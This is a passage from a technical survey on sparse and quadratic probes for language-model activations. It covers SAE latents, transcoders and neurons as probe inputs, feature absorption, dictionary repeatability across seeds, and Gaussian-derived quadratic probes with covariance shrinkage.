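The function $\phi$ determines which latents are active. Let $p = W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$ be the encoder's raw scores. Three common choices are:

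- ReLU, which keeps every positive score and sets the others to zero.
- TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. This $K$ has nothing to do with the probe's $k$.
- JumpReLU, which keeps $p_j$ if it exceeds a threshold $\theta_j$ and otherwise gives zero. Training learns a separate threshold for each latent.

The table applies them to two invented inputs, with $K=2$ and every threshold at 0.8.

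| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.5) | (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, −0.5) |
| ReLU | (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0) | (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0) |
| TopK | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) |

With TopK, a latent's value depends on what else is in the input. The second latent keeps its score of 0.7 here, but its value would drop to zero if two other latents had higher scores. With JumpReLU, the same score always gives the same value.

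A ReLU SAE normally needs an L1 penalty to keep most latents at zero, and the penalty also shrinks the nonzero values, as it does in the Lasso. A TopK SAE limits the number of active latents directly. JumpReLU SAEs usually train with a penalty on the number of active latents, regardless of how large their values are.

### What latents could add to a probe

In Pythia 1B, a probe needed three polysemantic neurons to separate "social security" from everything else. A dictionary with 131,000 entries could have a latent that is active only on this phrase. The probe would then need only that latent, so the researcher would have just one feature to inspect.

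For detection, a small probe may work better when examples are few or labels are unreliable, because it has fewer weights with which to fit noise. A dense probe on the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights, while a probe on one latent has one. However, the researcher still has to use the same few examples to find the right latent among many thousands.

The encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information about the label that the activation lacks. They may contain less, because the reconstruction is imperfect. They can therefore improve detection only by making the information easier to extract.

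The encoder also introduces errors. *Beyond SAEs* measured them on synthetic data, where the true value of each dictionary entry was known. For a ReLU SAE with about 3,000 latents, the encoder's values had an average correlation of 0.833 with the true ones. Keeping the same decoder but searching for the best values for each input raised the correlation to 0.975.

### Latents against the whole activation on 113 datasets

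Kantamneni and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) ran the broadest test of SAE latents as inputs to a detector. They collected 113 tasks with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline was on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a tweet expresses happiness. The texts had 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the test sets averaged 1,945 examples.

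For most of the study, the probes used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs were JumpReLU SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection, with about 16,000, 131,000 or one million latents. For each task, the team selected the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean difference and trained an L1-penalized logistic regression on them.

They compared these probes with five methods that read the raw activation:

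- logistic regression with a ridge penalty
- logistic regression on the activation's principal components, the directions in which it varies most
- nearest neighbours, which classifies an example by the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Each baseline had ten settings. For each task, the team picked the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, because picking the best test score from so many methods would have overstated performance. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two test AUCs is what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs as an option.

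This procedure requires validation data that resemble the test data. The two differ when labels are noisy or the test texts come from a different distribution, so in those cases the team compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe.

| Condition | What the team varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: up to 1,024 examples, roughly balanced | Slightly lower average AUC |
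| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Distribution shift | Altered test texts in eight tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

An SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks in the standard condition and on up to 40 in the harder conditions, so the procedure did sometimes select SAE probes. Including several of them could have put them at a disadvantage, because one might score best on validation by luck and then do badly on the test. But the best SAE probe also had a lower average AUC than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

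The team repeated the tests, except those for distribution shift, using Llama-3.1-8B and a TopK SAE. The SAE had a clearer advantage on a few tasks than it had on any task with Gemma, but again there was no average gain.

These results apply to current SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out that better SAEs would help. They also point out that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. In that case, a low win rate would be a poor measure of how well an SAE had captured those concepts.

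### A latent that worked only in English

The tests of distribution shift included three tasks with texts translated into another language. In one of these, the "living room" task, the latent whose automatic description mentions living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text.

To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and measured the latent's activation on each version. It was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The latent's description was accurate for English but omitted this dependence on language.

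Choosing latents by their descriptions did not solve the problem. Among the eight latents with the largest mean difference, the one described as being about scientific experiments ranked last for relevance but did best on French text. Its AUC was 0.648, compared with 0.640 for the living-room latent. The team suspects that the description was poor or that the French test texts had some accidental regularity.

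### How readable the best latents are

Latents may still be useful for interpretation even when they do not improve detection. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues took the 128 latents with the largest mean difference, trained a one-latent probe on each, and had GPT-4o describe the best one. Some of the results are below.

| Concept | AUC of the best latent | Gist of its description |
|---|---|---|
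| Basketball players among athletes | 0.943 | Basketball teams, players and terms |
| Fake news | 0.968 | Conspiracy theories and secretive organisations |
| Italy | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Headlines from the Obama years | 0.782 | Strings of numbers, often mathematical |

The basketball description matches the concept. The fake-news description does not, but it suggests how the probe works and which fake stories it might miss. For Italy, the high AUC suggests that the latent responds to Italian things and that the description is wrong. The latent for Obama-era headlines may well be predictive because of a spurious correlation in the dataset.

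A dense probe gives no such list. Its highest-scoring texts were enough to reveal the faults in the punctuation and CoLA datasets, but they mix together everything the probe responds to, while an SAE probe separates its evidence into several latents. Public databases also describe many latents already, which makes a first inspection quick.

Selecting fewer features usually makes a probe less accurate. On nearly all the tasks, AUC rose steadily as Kantamneni and colleagues increased the number of latents from 1 to 512.

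### Why two other studies favoured autoencoders

Two other studies concluded that SAE features make better classifiers: *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) and *Sparse autoencoder features for classifications and transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Kantamneni and colleagues dispute both conclusions and describe the studies as follows.

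Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one synthetic dataset about biological weapons. They took the maximum of each latent over all the tokens in a text, and did the same with each raw activation coordinate for the baseline.

Max pooling was applied to both the latents and the raw coordinates of the residual stream. It works poorly on the raw coordinates and much better on latents, because a latent's maximum shows whether its concept appeared anywhere in the text.

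Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation on a random sample of their datasets, using 128 latents. They gave the baseline an attention-pooled probe.

| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the last row, each side used whichever kind of pooling scored better in validation. The SAE's apparent success in the middle row thus came largely from its access to the whole text, which the baseline lacked. The percentages correspond to only 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, although the team reports sampling 60 datasets.

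Bricken and colleagues may also have used a dataset on which SAEs help. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this because they did not have access to the dataset.

Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE probes outperformed their baselines on several safety-related datasets. They pooled latents over many tokens, then set each pooled value to 1 if it exceeded a threshold of 1 and to 0 otherwise. Their baselines read only one token, so the comparison favoured the SAEs in the same way as the middle row of the table. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same threshold to their own pooled latents, the SAE probes did worse.

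Gallifant and colleagues also let their probes use every latent in the dictionary, so their result concerns only detection and doesn't show that a small set of latents works well.

### When a specific latent replaces a general one

A single latent can miss part of a concept even when the activation represents the concept perfectly. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that mark a word's first letter. A latent for words beginning with S might be active on nearly all such words but not on "short", because a latent specific to "short" marks the first letter instead. They called this "feature absorption".

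It happens because training favours fewer active latents. Suppose the activation for any word beginning with S contains the vector $g$, and the activation for "short" also contains $s$, where $g$ and $s$ are perpendicular and have length one. To rebuild "short", an SAE with one latent for $g$ and one for $s$ must activate both with a value of 1.

Suppose the second latent's direction is $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ instead. That latent can then reconstruct "short" by itself, with a value of $\sqrt{2}$. The reconstruction is just as good, but the number of active latents falls from two to one, and the sum of their values from 2 to 1.41. Both a limit on the number of active latents and an L1 penalty favour this arrangement. It has no drawback elsewhere, because "short" always begins with S.

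The encoder can easily produce it. If the general latent's encoder direction is $g - s$, its score is 1 on other words beginning with S and 0 on "short".

Absorption lowers the score of a probe with $k=1$. Suppose ten specific latents have each taken over a different 2% of the words beginning with S, and the general latent is active only on the remaining 80%. The other 20% tie with the negatives at zero, so the AUC is $0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.90$. A dense probe on the raw activation can read $g$ directly and reach an AUC of 1.

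Raising $k$ improves the probe slowly. The general latent and four specific ones cover 88% of the words and give an AUC of 0.94, while covering every word takes 11 latents. Ranking latents by mean difference may also miss the specific ones. Each has a mean difference of about 0.03, compared with 0.8 for the general latent, so many irrelevant latents could rank above them.

Absorption also makes the selected latent easy to misinterpret. The general latent stays inactive on some words beginning with S, but the examples that activate it most strongly would all support the description "words beginning with S". Only a deliberate search for the exceptions would reveal them.

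### Sparse probing as a score for autoencoders

SAEBench, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), is a set of tests for SAEs that includes sparse probing. For each labelled task, it combines each latent's values across a text's tokens, picks the few latents with the largest mean difference between classes, and trains a small classifier on them. An SAE scores well if a few of its latents predict the labels accurately on new texts. Developers can use the average score over tasks to compare SAEs.

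An SAE's sparse probing score measures how concentrated the information about familiar concepts is in its latents. This tests usefulness more directly than reconstruction error does, because an SAE can reduce reconstruction error without producing any latent that a person would recognise. But a good score doesn't mean the SAE is better than the raw activation, because the score is only used to rank SAEs against one another.

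The differences between SAEs may also be small. Kantamneni and colleagues probed SAEs of eight designs that the SAEBench team had trained on Gemma-2-2B. The designs dated from October 2023 to December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better when the probes used 16 latents, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The score covers only a small part of a dictionary. With 100 tasks and five latents per task, it depends on at most 500 latents, or about 0.4% of a dictionary of 131,000. The other latents could be uninterpretable without affecting the score.

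A high sparse probing score doesn't show that a selected latent represents the concept. The latent may respond more strongly to something that the negative examples don't contain, and SAEs with core parts frozen at random values can score nearly as well as trained ones. Absorption can lower the score of an SAE whose latents are precise but specific. SAEBench includes a separate test for absorption, and someone choosing an SAE for interpretation should look at both results.

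### Neurons against transcoders in 2026

More recent work has compared learned dictionaries with a stronger neuron baseline. Transcoders have the same form as SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders provide that the layer's own neurons do not.

They studied gated MLPs, which are common in current models. In these layers, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms:

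$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are two different weighted sums of the layer's input. Because $u_i$ can be positive or negative, a neuron can be strongly active in either direction, often on unrelated inputs. The researchers therefore treated each neuron as two features, one for each sign. They kept only the largest activations on each token and set the others to zero, which made the neurons as sparse as a transcoder's features.

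On the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, these neurons matched or beat the transcoder in all eight comparisons, which covered Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The transcoders did better mainly on two-word compounds.

There was therefore little reason to train a transcoder for detection with a small probe. Transcoder features and neurons differed much more in what they responded to. In the test on 1,500 phrases, most of the selected transcoder features responded most strongly to the target phrase, but almost none of the selected neurons did. The exception was Gemma 4 26B A4B, where 20.1% of the selected neurons did. This model is a mixture of experts, which splits its MLP layers into many separate parts and so has far more neurons.

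The researchers also used an automated test of how easily the texts that activate a feature can be told apart from other texts. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only their strongest activations, but noticeably worse across the full range of activations. A person who reads only a neuron's top examples will therefore tend to overestimate how specific the neuron is.

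In one case, transcoder features were clearly easier to interpret than neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, and none was specific to red. The transcoder had features for red that combined two to four neurons.

Many other transcoder features were nearly copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski defined a neuron feature as one whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of one neuron. These features accounted for about half of all feature activity in the later layers of most models they tested.

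### Agreement between transcoders trained from different seeds

A short list of latents is less useful if retraining the dictionary with a different random seed would produce a different list. The seed determines the values that training starts from. Neurons don't have this problem because they are part of the model under study, so repeating the analysis doesn't change them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured agreement by training pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed within each pair. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had one with similar encoder and decoder directions (a cosine similarity above 0.7 for each).

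| Features in the transcoder | Shared features | Share of the dictionary | Neuron features among those shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 31% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubled the number of shared features. The largest dictionary had about 22,000 of them, roughly the number of neurons in the layer (20,480, counting positive and negative activations separately). A researcher who picks a feature at random from the largest dictionary would therefore probably not find it again after retraining. The study did not measure how often features selected by a probe recur, and these are not a random sample.

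Some of the disagreement comes from the training method. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the features that did not match a neuron often stayed close to their random starting directions. In JumpReLU transcoders, the study also found many shared features that did not match neurons, so the table may not apply to other designs.

The neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' accuracy in modeling how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. But the researchers doubt that sparse probing can settle whether dictionaries represent concepts better than neurons, because a probe can score well on a feature that is only correlated with the concept.

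### Sparse coding and more repeatable dictionaries

*Beyond SAEs* tries to make learned dictionaries more repeatable by removing the encoder. Its method, ConSDL, solves an optimisation problem for every activation $x$:

$$\min_{f \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W_{\text{dec}}f - b_{\text{dec}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j$$

This is the Lasso with non-negative weights, using the activation as the label and the dictionary entries as the features. The method then refits the non-zero weights without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage, and uses the refitted weights to update the dictionary. A further penalty discourages entries that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

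The study compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, and two image models. It trained each dictionary from three seeds and matched the entries of each pair of runs. Averaged over all settings, ConSDL's matched directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, compared with about 0.71 for the average SAE. The values of its matched entries had a correlation of 0.78, compared with about 0.57 for the average SAE. ConSDL's gains over the best SAE on each measure were smaller, at 1.9% for cosine similarity and 13.3% for correlation.

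Greater repeatability did not make the dictionary a better input for probes. The table shows the average AUC over the 113 language tasks for dictionaries with 12,288 entries, about 128 of which are active at a time.

| Dictionary | Pythia-160M, $k=1$ | Pythia-160M, $k=5$ | GPT-2 Small, $k=1$ | GPT-2 Small, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| TopK SAE | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
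| BatchTopK SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| MP-SAE | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| iSAE | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Apart from MP-SAE, all the methods scored within 0.03 of one another in every column. Using five entries instead of one usually changed the score more than switching dictionaries did. Probing scores alone would therefore reveal almost nothing about how much more repeatable some of these dictionaries are than others.

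ConSDL's entries also tend to be more specific, which may help explain why its probing scores are no higher. In Pythia-160M, one ReLU latent for baseball corresponded to several ConSDL entries, including ones for team names, pitching and field positions. The broad latent is better for a one-feature probe that has to detect any mention of baseball. The specific entries reveal more about what the model distinguishes within the subject, though each would have low recall as a baseball detector.

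On the image model CLIP, a ConSDL dictionary of this size had about 9,000 entries that recurred across seeds, versus 4,000 for a ReLU SAE, and larger ConSDL dictionaries had more such entries. The slow growth that Shabalin and Piotrowski found may therefore reflect how their transcoders were trained rather than a limit on what a dictionary can find. This comparison is inconclusive because the two studies used different models and different kinds of dictionary. ConSDL also takes more computation, because it solves an optimisation problem for every activation instead of running an encoder, and *Beyond SAEs* did not test it on models with billions of parameters.

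## Adding variances and pairwise products: quadratic probes

Neurons, latents and raw coordinates respond to different things, but the sparse probes described so far combine them in the same way, by adding them up with weights. A weighted sum works well when a concept shifts the averages of some features. A concept can also change how widely a feature varies, or whether two features rise together, while every average stays the same. A quadratic probe can use such changes because it also has weights for squares and pairwise products:

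$$s(x) = x^\top Q x + w^\top x + b$$

The matrix $Q$ is symmetric. Its diagonal entries multiply the squares $x_j^2$, and its off-diagonal entries multiply the products $x_i x_j$. When $Q = 0$, the probe is linear.

### Deriving the rule from two Gaussian classes

Suppose that a layer's features have a Gaussian distribution in each class, with mean $\mu_+$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_+$ on positives and $\mu_-$ and $\Sigma_-$ on negatives. A covariance matrix has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. For $d$ features, the log-density of the positives is

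$$\log p(x \mid +) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_+)^\top \Sigma_+^{-1}(x-\mu_+) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma_+| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

and the negatives have the same formula with their own mean and covariance. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds that $x$ is positive are $\log p(x \mid +) - \log p(x \mid -) + \log(p_+/p_-)$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the shares of the two classes. The terms in $2\pi$ cancel. Multiplying out the rest gives a quadratic probe with

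$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Sigma_-^{-1} - \Sigma_+^{-1}\right), \qquad w = \Sigma_+^{-1}\mu_+ - \Sigma_-^{-1}\mu_-$$

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_-^\top\Sigma_-^{-1}\mu_- - \mu_+^\top\Sigma_+^{-1}\mu_+\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_-|}{|\Sigma_+|} + \log\frac{p_+}{p_-}$$

If the classes are Gaussian, predicting "positive" whenever this score exceeds zero gives the lowest possible error rate. Statisticians call this method quadratic discriminant analysis. With two features, its boundary can be a straight line, an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola.

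If the two covariance matrices are equal, $Q$ is zero and $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, so the rule is linear and the method is linear discriminant analysis. If $\Sigma$ is also a multiple of the identity matrix, $w$ points along the mean difference. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) uses this result to justify quadratic probes on language models, because under the Gaussian assumption a linear probe is enough only when the concept does not change the covariances.

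The inverse covariance also explains how a linear probe can use a feature with no mean difference. In the earlier suppressor example, $A = y + c$ and $B = c$, where $c$ has variance 4. If we add independent noise with variance 0.1 to each, then within each class both have variance 4.1 and their covariance is 4. The mean difference is $(2, 0)$, and multiplying it by the inverse covariance gives weights of about $(10.1, -9.9)$. $B$ gets a large weight because it covaries with $A$.

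### What squares and products can detect

Consider a single feature that has a mean of zero in both classes, a variance of 9 on positives and a variance of 1 on negatives. With equally common classes, the log-odds are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - \tfrac{1}{18}x^2 - \log 3 = \tfrac{4}{9}x^2 - 1.10$$

which is positive when $|x|$ exceeds 1.57. This rule is right on 60% of positives and 88% of negatives, for an accuracy of about 74%.

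The class means are equal here, so a linear probe fit by logistic regression gives the feature a weight of zero. The feature's AUC is exactly 0.5. The threshold that maximizes accuracy gives the rule $x > 1.57$, which catches the large positive values but misses the large negative ones, so it is right 62% of the time. Squaring the feature raises the AUC to about 0.80.

Products detect changes in how two features vary together. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, but their correlation is 0.8 on positives and $-0.8$ on negatives. The formula for $Q$ then gives zeros on the diagonal, and the log-odds are proportional to $x_1x_2$. Predicting "positive" when the two features have the same sign is right about 80% of the time. A *diagonal* quadratic probe, which has squares but no products, would be at chance because neither feature's variance depends on the class.

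Rotating the axes can turn products of features into squares, and squares into products. For example, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ has a variance of 3.6 on positives and 0.4 on negatives, so a probe that uses only $(x_1 + x_2)^2$ would work. Whether a probe needs a product to detect a concept therefore depends on which features it reads.

### One fitted Gaussian for every subset

Joint selection normally requires fitting a new probe to every candidate set of features. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) avoids the refitting by using a Gaussian model. If a set of features is jointly Gaussian, any subset of them is also Gaussian, with the same means, variances and covariances. The probe for coordinates 3, 17 and 402 therefore uses the formulas above with only those three entries of each mean vector and the corresponding nine entries of each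 covariance matrix.

Greedy selection relies heavily on this shortcut. It starts with no coordinates and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the log-likelihood on held-out data. Choosing 50 of 768 coordinates this way means scoring 37,175 sets. Training a separate probe for each set would be impractical when the study covers many languages and grammatical attributes, but the Gaussian method needs only one fit per attribute.

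The team applied the method to grammatical attributes such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. They compared the last layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every context. They fitted the Gaussians on training text, selected 50 coordinates on validation text and scored them on test text. To handle attributes with more than two values, the method fits one Gaussian to each value and compares the values' posterior probabilities.

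On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 coordinates captured a reasonable amount of information about an attribute, compared with about 10 for fastText. Two BERT coordinates largely separated the English past and present tenses. With 50 coordinates, accuracy was about as high as with the whole vector.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues preferred normalised mutual information to accuracy. It measures the share of the uncertainty about an attribute that the probe removes. Accuracy was misleading on Latin, where the probes were right slightly more than 65% of the time but had learned almost nothing, since always guessing the most common value would score 65%. With two coordinates, normalised mutual information was 0.306 for fastText, about twice the value for BERT. With 50 coordinates, the gap between fastText and BERT narrowed to 0.053.

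Adding a coordinate to a probe cannot lower the true mutual information, but the estimates began to fall after a certain number of coordinates. The team attributes this to coordinates that are not Gaussian. To compensate, they reported for each set the highest estimate from any smaller set inside it. This correction does not change how coordinates are ranked, so an informative coordinate can still rank low if a Gaussian describes it badly. For example, they found a pair of fastText coordinates that carried information about grammatical number in Portuguese but that the Gaussian probe had not favoured.

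### Learning a probe that works on any subset

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, still used one fit for all subsets but dropped the Gaussian assumption. They trained a single linear probe on random subsets of the coordinates, setting the others to zero, so its weights had to work reasonably well with any subset. The latent variable in the title is the subset, $C$, which is part of the model but is not recorded in the data.

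Ideally, training would average the probe's predictions over all $2^{768}$ subsets. Since that is impossible, the researchers also learned a distribution over subsets, $q(C)$, and maximised a lower bound:

$$\log\sum_{C} p(C)\,p_\theta(y \mid x_C) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{C \sim q}\big[\log p(C)\,p_\theta(y \mid x_C)\big] + H(q)$$

Here $p(C)$ is a uniform prior, $x_C$ is the activation with the other coordinates set to zero, and $\theta$ contains the probe's weights. The first term on the right favors subsets from which the probe predicts well, and the entropy $H(q)$ keeps $q$ from settling on one subset. Each training step estimates the bound from five sampled subsets.

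The researchers tried two forms of $q$. Poisson sampling includes each coordinate independently, with its own probability. Conditional Poisson sampling first draws the subset's size uniformly, then draws a subset of that size, favouring coordinates with larger learned weights. It therefore trains the probe on small subsets as often as on large ones. Learned on/off gates also sample features at random, but their penalty pushes towards one small set, whereas in this method a greedy search selects the features after training.

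They compared the methods on 29 combinations of language and grammatical attribute in multilingual BERT, using 100 random subsets of each size. For the linear baseline, they trained a probe on all 768 coordinates and set those outside the subset to zero during testing. The table gives accuracy and normalised mutual information (NMI).

| Coordinates | Linear, accuracy | Conditional Poisson, accuracy | Gaussian, accuracy | Linear, NMI | Conditional Poisson, NMI | Gaussian, NMI |
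|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.69 | −0.28 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.18 | −1.20 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.84 | −0.06 | 0.31 | −3.97 |
| 250 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.54 | −61.7 |
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.69 | −413.8 |
| 768 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.71 | −1,067 |

The Gaussian probe was the most accurate up to 250 coordinates, yet its NMI collapsed. A negative NMI means that the probe's probabilities are worse than using each label's overall frequency as its probability. Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, while NMI also penalises misplaced confidence, and the Gaussian probe often gave the wrong label a probability near 1. Its squared terms can produce such extreme probabilities from a single coordinate. For example, if a coordinate has the same mean in both classes but variances of 1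 and 1.5, a value ten standard deviations from the mean, measured using the smaller variance, shifts the odds by a factor of about 14 million.

Stańczak and colleagues attribute the Gaussian probe's strength on small subsets to the curved boundaries its quadratic terms produce, but it may instead come from having parameters suited to each subset, which the shared weights lack. On six of the 29 combinations, they retrained a probe separately for every subset, which took hours where the other methods took seconds or minutes. The retrained probes were more accurate than conditional Poisson by 0.03 at 10 coordinates, 0.10 at 50 and 0.08 at 100. The Gaussian probe's lead over conditional Poisson in the table is no larger than this at any of the three sizes.

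With all 768 coordinates, that advantage disappears, and the ordinary linear probe was 0.08 more accurate than the Gaussian one.

### The number of parameters

A full quadratic probe on $d$ features has one constant, $d$ linear weights, $d$ weights on squares and $d(d-1)/2$ weights on pairwise products, for a total of $(d+1)(d+2)/2$ parameters. Restricting $Q$ reduces this total considerably.

| Probe | 16 features | 512 features | 4,096 features |
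|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17 | 513 | 4,097 |
| Linear and squares | 33 | 1,025 | 8,193 |
| Linear and one product of two weighted sums | 49 | 1,537 | 12,289 |
| Linear and four such products | 145 | 4,609 | 36,865 |
| Full quadratic | 153 | 131,841 | 8,394,753 |

Sparsity makes a full quadratic probe practical. A probe on 16 preselected features can include every square and product and still have fewer parameters than a linear probe on 512 features. A person can also inspect all 120 products. The parameter count grows quickly with degree, and a cubic probe on the same 16 features would have 969 parameters.

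Features should have a mean of zero before the researcher multiplies them. If a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, its square is almost linear in the feature, with a correlation above 0.99. The probe would then have two near-copies of one feature, and a large weight on the square would be weak evidence that the feature's spread matters.

### Estimating covariances from too few examples

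The Gaussian formulas need the inverse of each class's covariance matrix, which may not exist. A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ examples has nonzero variance along at most $n-1$ independent directions. If a class has 300 examples and the activation has 4,096 coordinates, then all the examples have the same value along at least 3,797 independent directions. The estimated variance along those directions is zero, so the matrix has no inverse. The problem is worst for rare concepts, because three positive examples give a noisy but usable estimate of the mean and almost no information about the covariance.

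The problem does not disappear as soon as examples outnumber features. With 1,024 examples of 512 independent features, each with variance 1, the estimated variances along different directions range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Their inverses range from about 12 to 0.34, so the probe gives far too much influence to directions that happened to vary little in the sample. The errors also differ between the two classes, so even if the true covariances are equal, the probe will acquire a quadratic term that is entirely noise. Linear discriminant analysis suffers less because it estimates a single covariance from both classes.

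Shrinkage stabilises the estimate by mixing it with something simpler. In the example, an equal mixture with the identity matrix narrows the range of the inverses to between about 0.5 and 1.8. Zhu and Khalili use a version that also borrows from the other class:

$$\lambda\,\bar v_\pm I + (1-\lambda)(S_\pm + S)$$

where $S_\pm$ is one class's estimated covariance matrix, $S$ is the estimate from both classes, $\bar v_\pm$ is the class's average variance over the $d$ features, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$, both matrices are multiples of the identity. If the multiples are equal, all that remains is the mean difference. A single setting therefore moves the probe from a flexible rule towards the simplest one, and validation data can choose it. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had a similar safeguard, a Bayesian prior that pulled each covariance matrix towards its own diagonal.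 They also left out any attribute value with fewer than 100 distinct words in the training, validation or test text.

A diagonal covariance goes further and sets all the covariances to zero. Each class then needs only $d$ variances, which can be estimated even from a small sample. But the probe treats features as independent, so it cannot detect a change in correlation. It also counts two copies of a feature as separate evidence, which makes its probabilities too extreme.

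A low-rank form skips the covariances and trains $Q$ directly, while allowing it only a few products of weighted sums:

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_{r=1}^{R} (u_r^\top x)(v_r^\top x)$$

A related tensor form uses squares of single weighted sums, $\sum_r \lambda_r (u_r^\top x)^2$, and extends to higher degrees by replacing the square with a cube or higher power. Each product in the product form can be written using two squares, since $ab = \frac{1}{4}\left[(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2\right]$. Both forms can handle thousands of coordinates, but neither is $k$-sparse, because every $u_r$ may have a non-zero entry for every feature.

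Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue that quadratic probes should be restricted to low rank rather than to a few terms. They prove that if two models produce the same outputs, then, under standard conditions, an invertible linear map plus a shift turns one model's final-layer activations into the other's. What a type of probe can express should therefore not depend on the choice of coordinates. A low-rank probe stays low-rank after a change of coordinates, because each weighted sum becomes another weighted sum, but a short list of squares and products can grow. For example, replacing $x_1$ with $x_1 + x_2$ turns the single term $x_1^2$ into $x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + x_2^2$. In their test, a full quadratic probe gave identical scores after a random change of coordinates, up to rounding error. A probe restricted to the 50 terms that had mattered in the old coordinates did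 much worse than predicting a constant.

The same complaint applies to every $k$-sparse linear probe, but it matters less for neurons than for the residual stream. A researcher looking for a few neurons wants to know about those axes in particular, and the nonlinearity in an MLP layer gives them a special role. In the residual stream, nothing in the architecture explains why the product of coordinates 12 and 340 should be informative.

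### How preselection can lose a product

Preselecting 16 features reduces the compute a quadratic probe takes, but ranking features one at a time can discard features whose product predicts the label. The standard example is XOR (exclusive or). Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the label be positive when they are equal.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | Label |
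|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | Positive |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | Positive |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | Negative |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | Negative |

The product matches the label perfectly, but each feature alone is $+1$ half the time in both classes, so its mean difference and its mutual information with the label are zero, and its AUC is 0.5. If a researcher keeps 1,024 of 16,384 neurons by mean difference, and these two rank at random, the chance of keeping both is about 1 in 256. If the researcher keeps 16 of 4,096 features, the chance falls to about 1 in 70,000.

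Greedy selection also misses the pair, because neither feature improves the probe when added alone. An L1 penalty on the linear weights likewise leaves both weights at zero.

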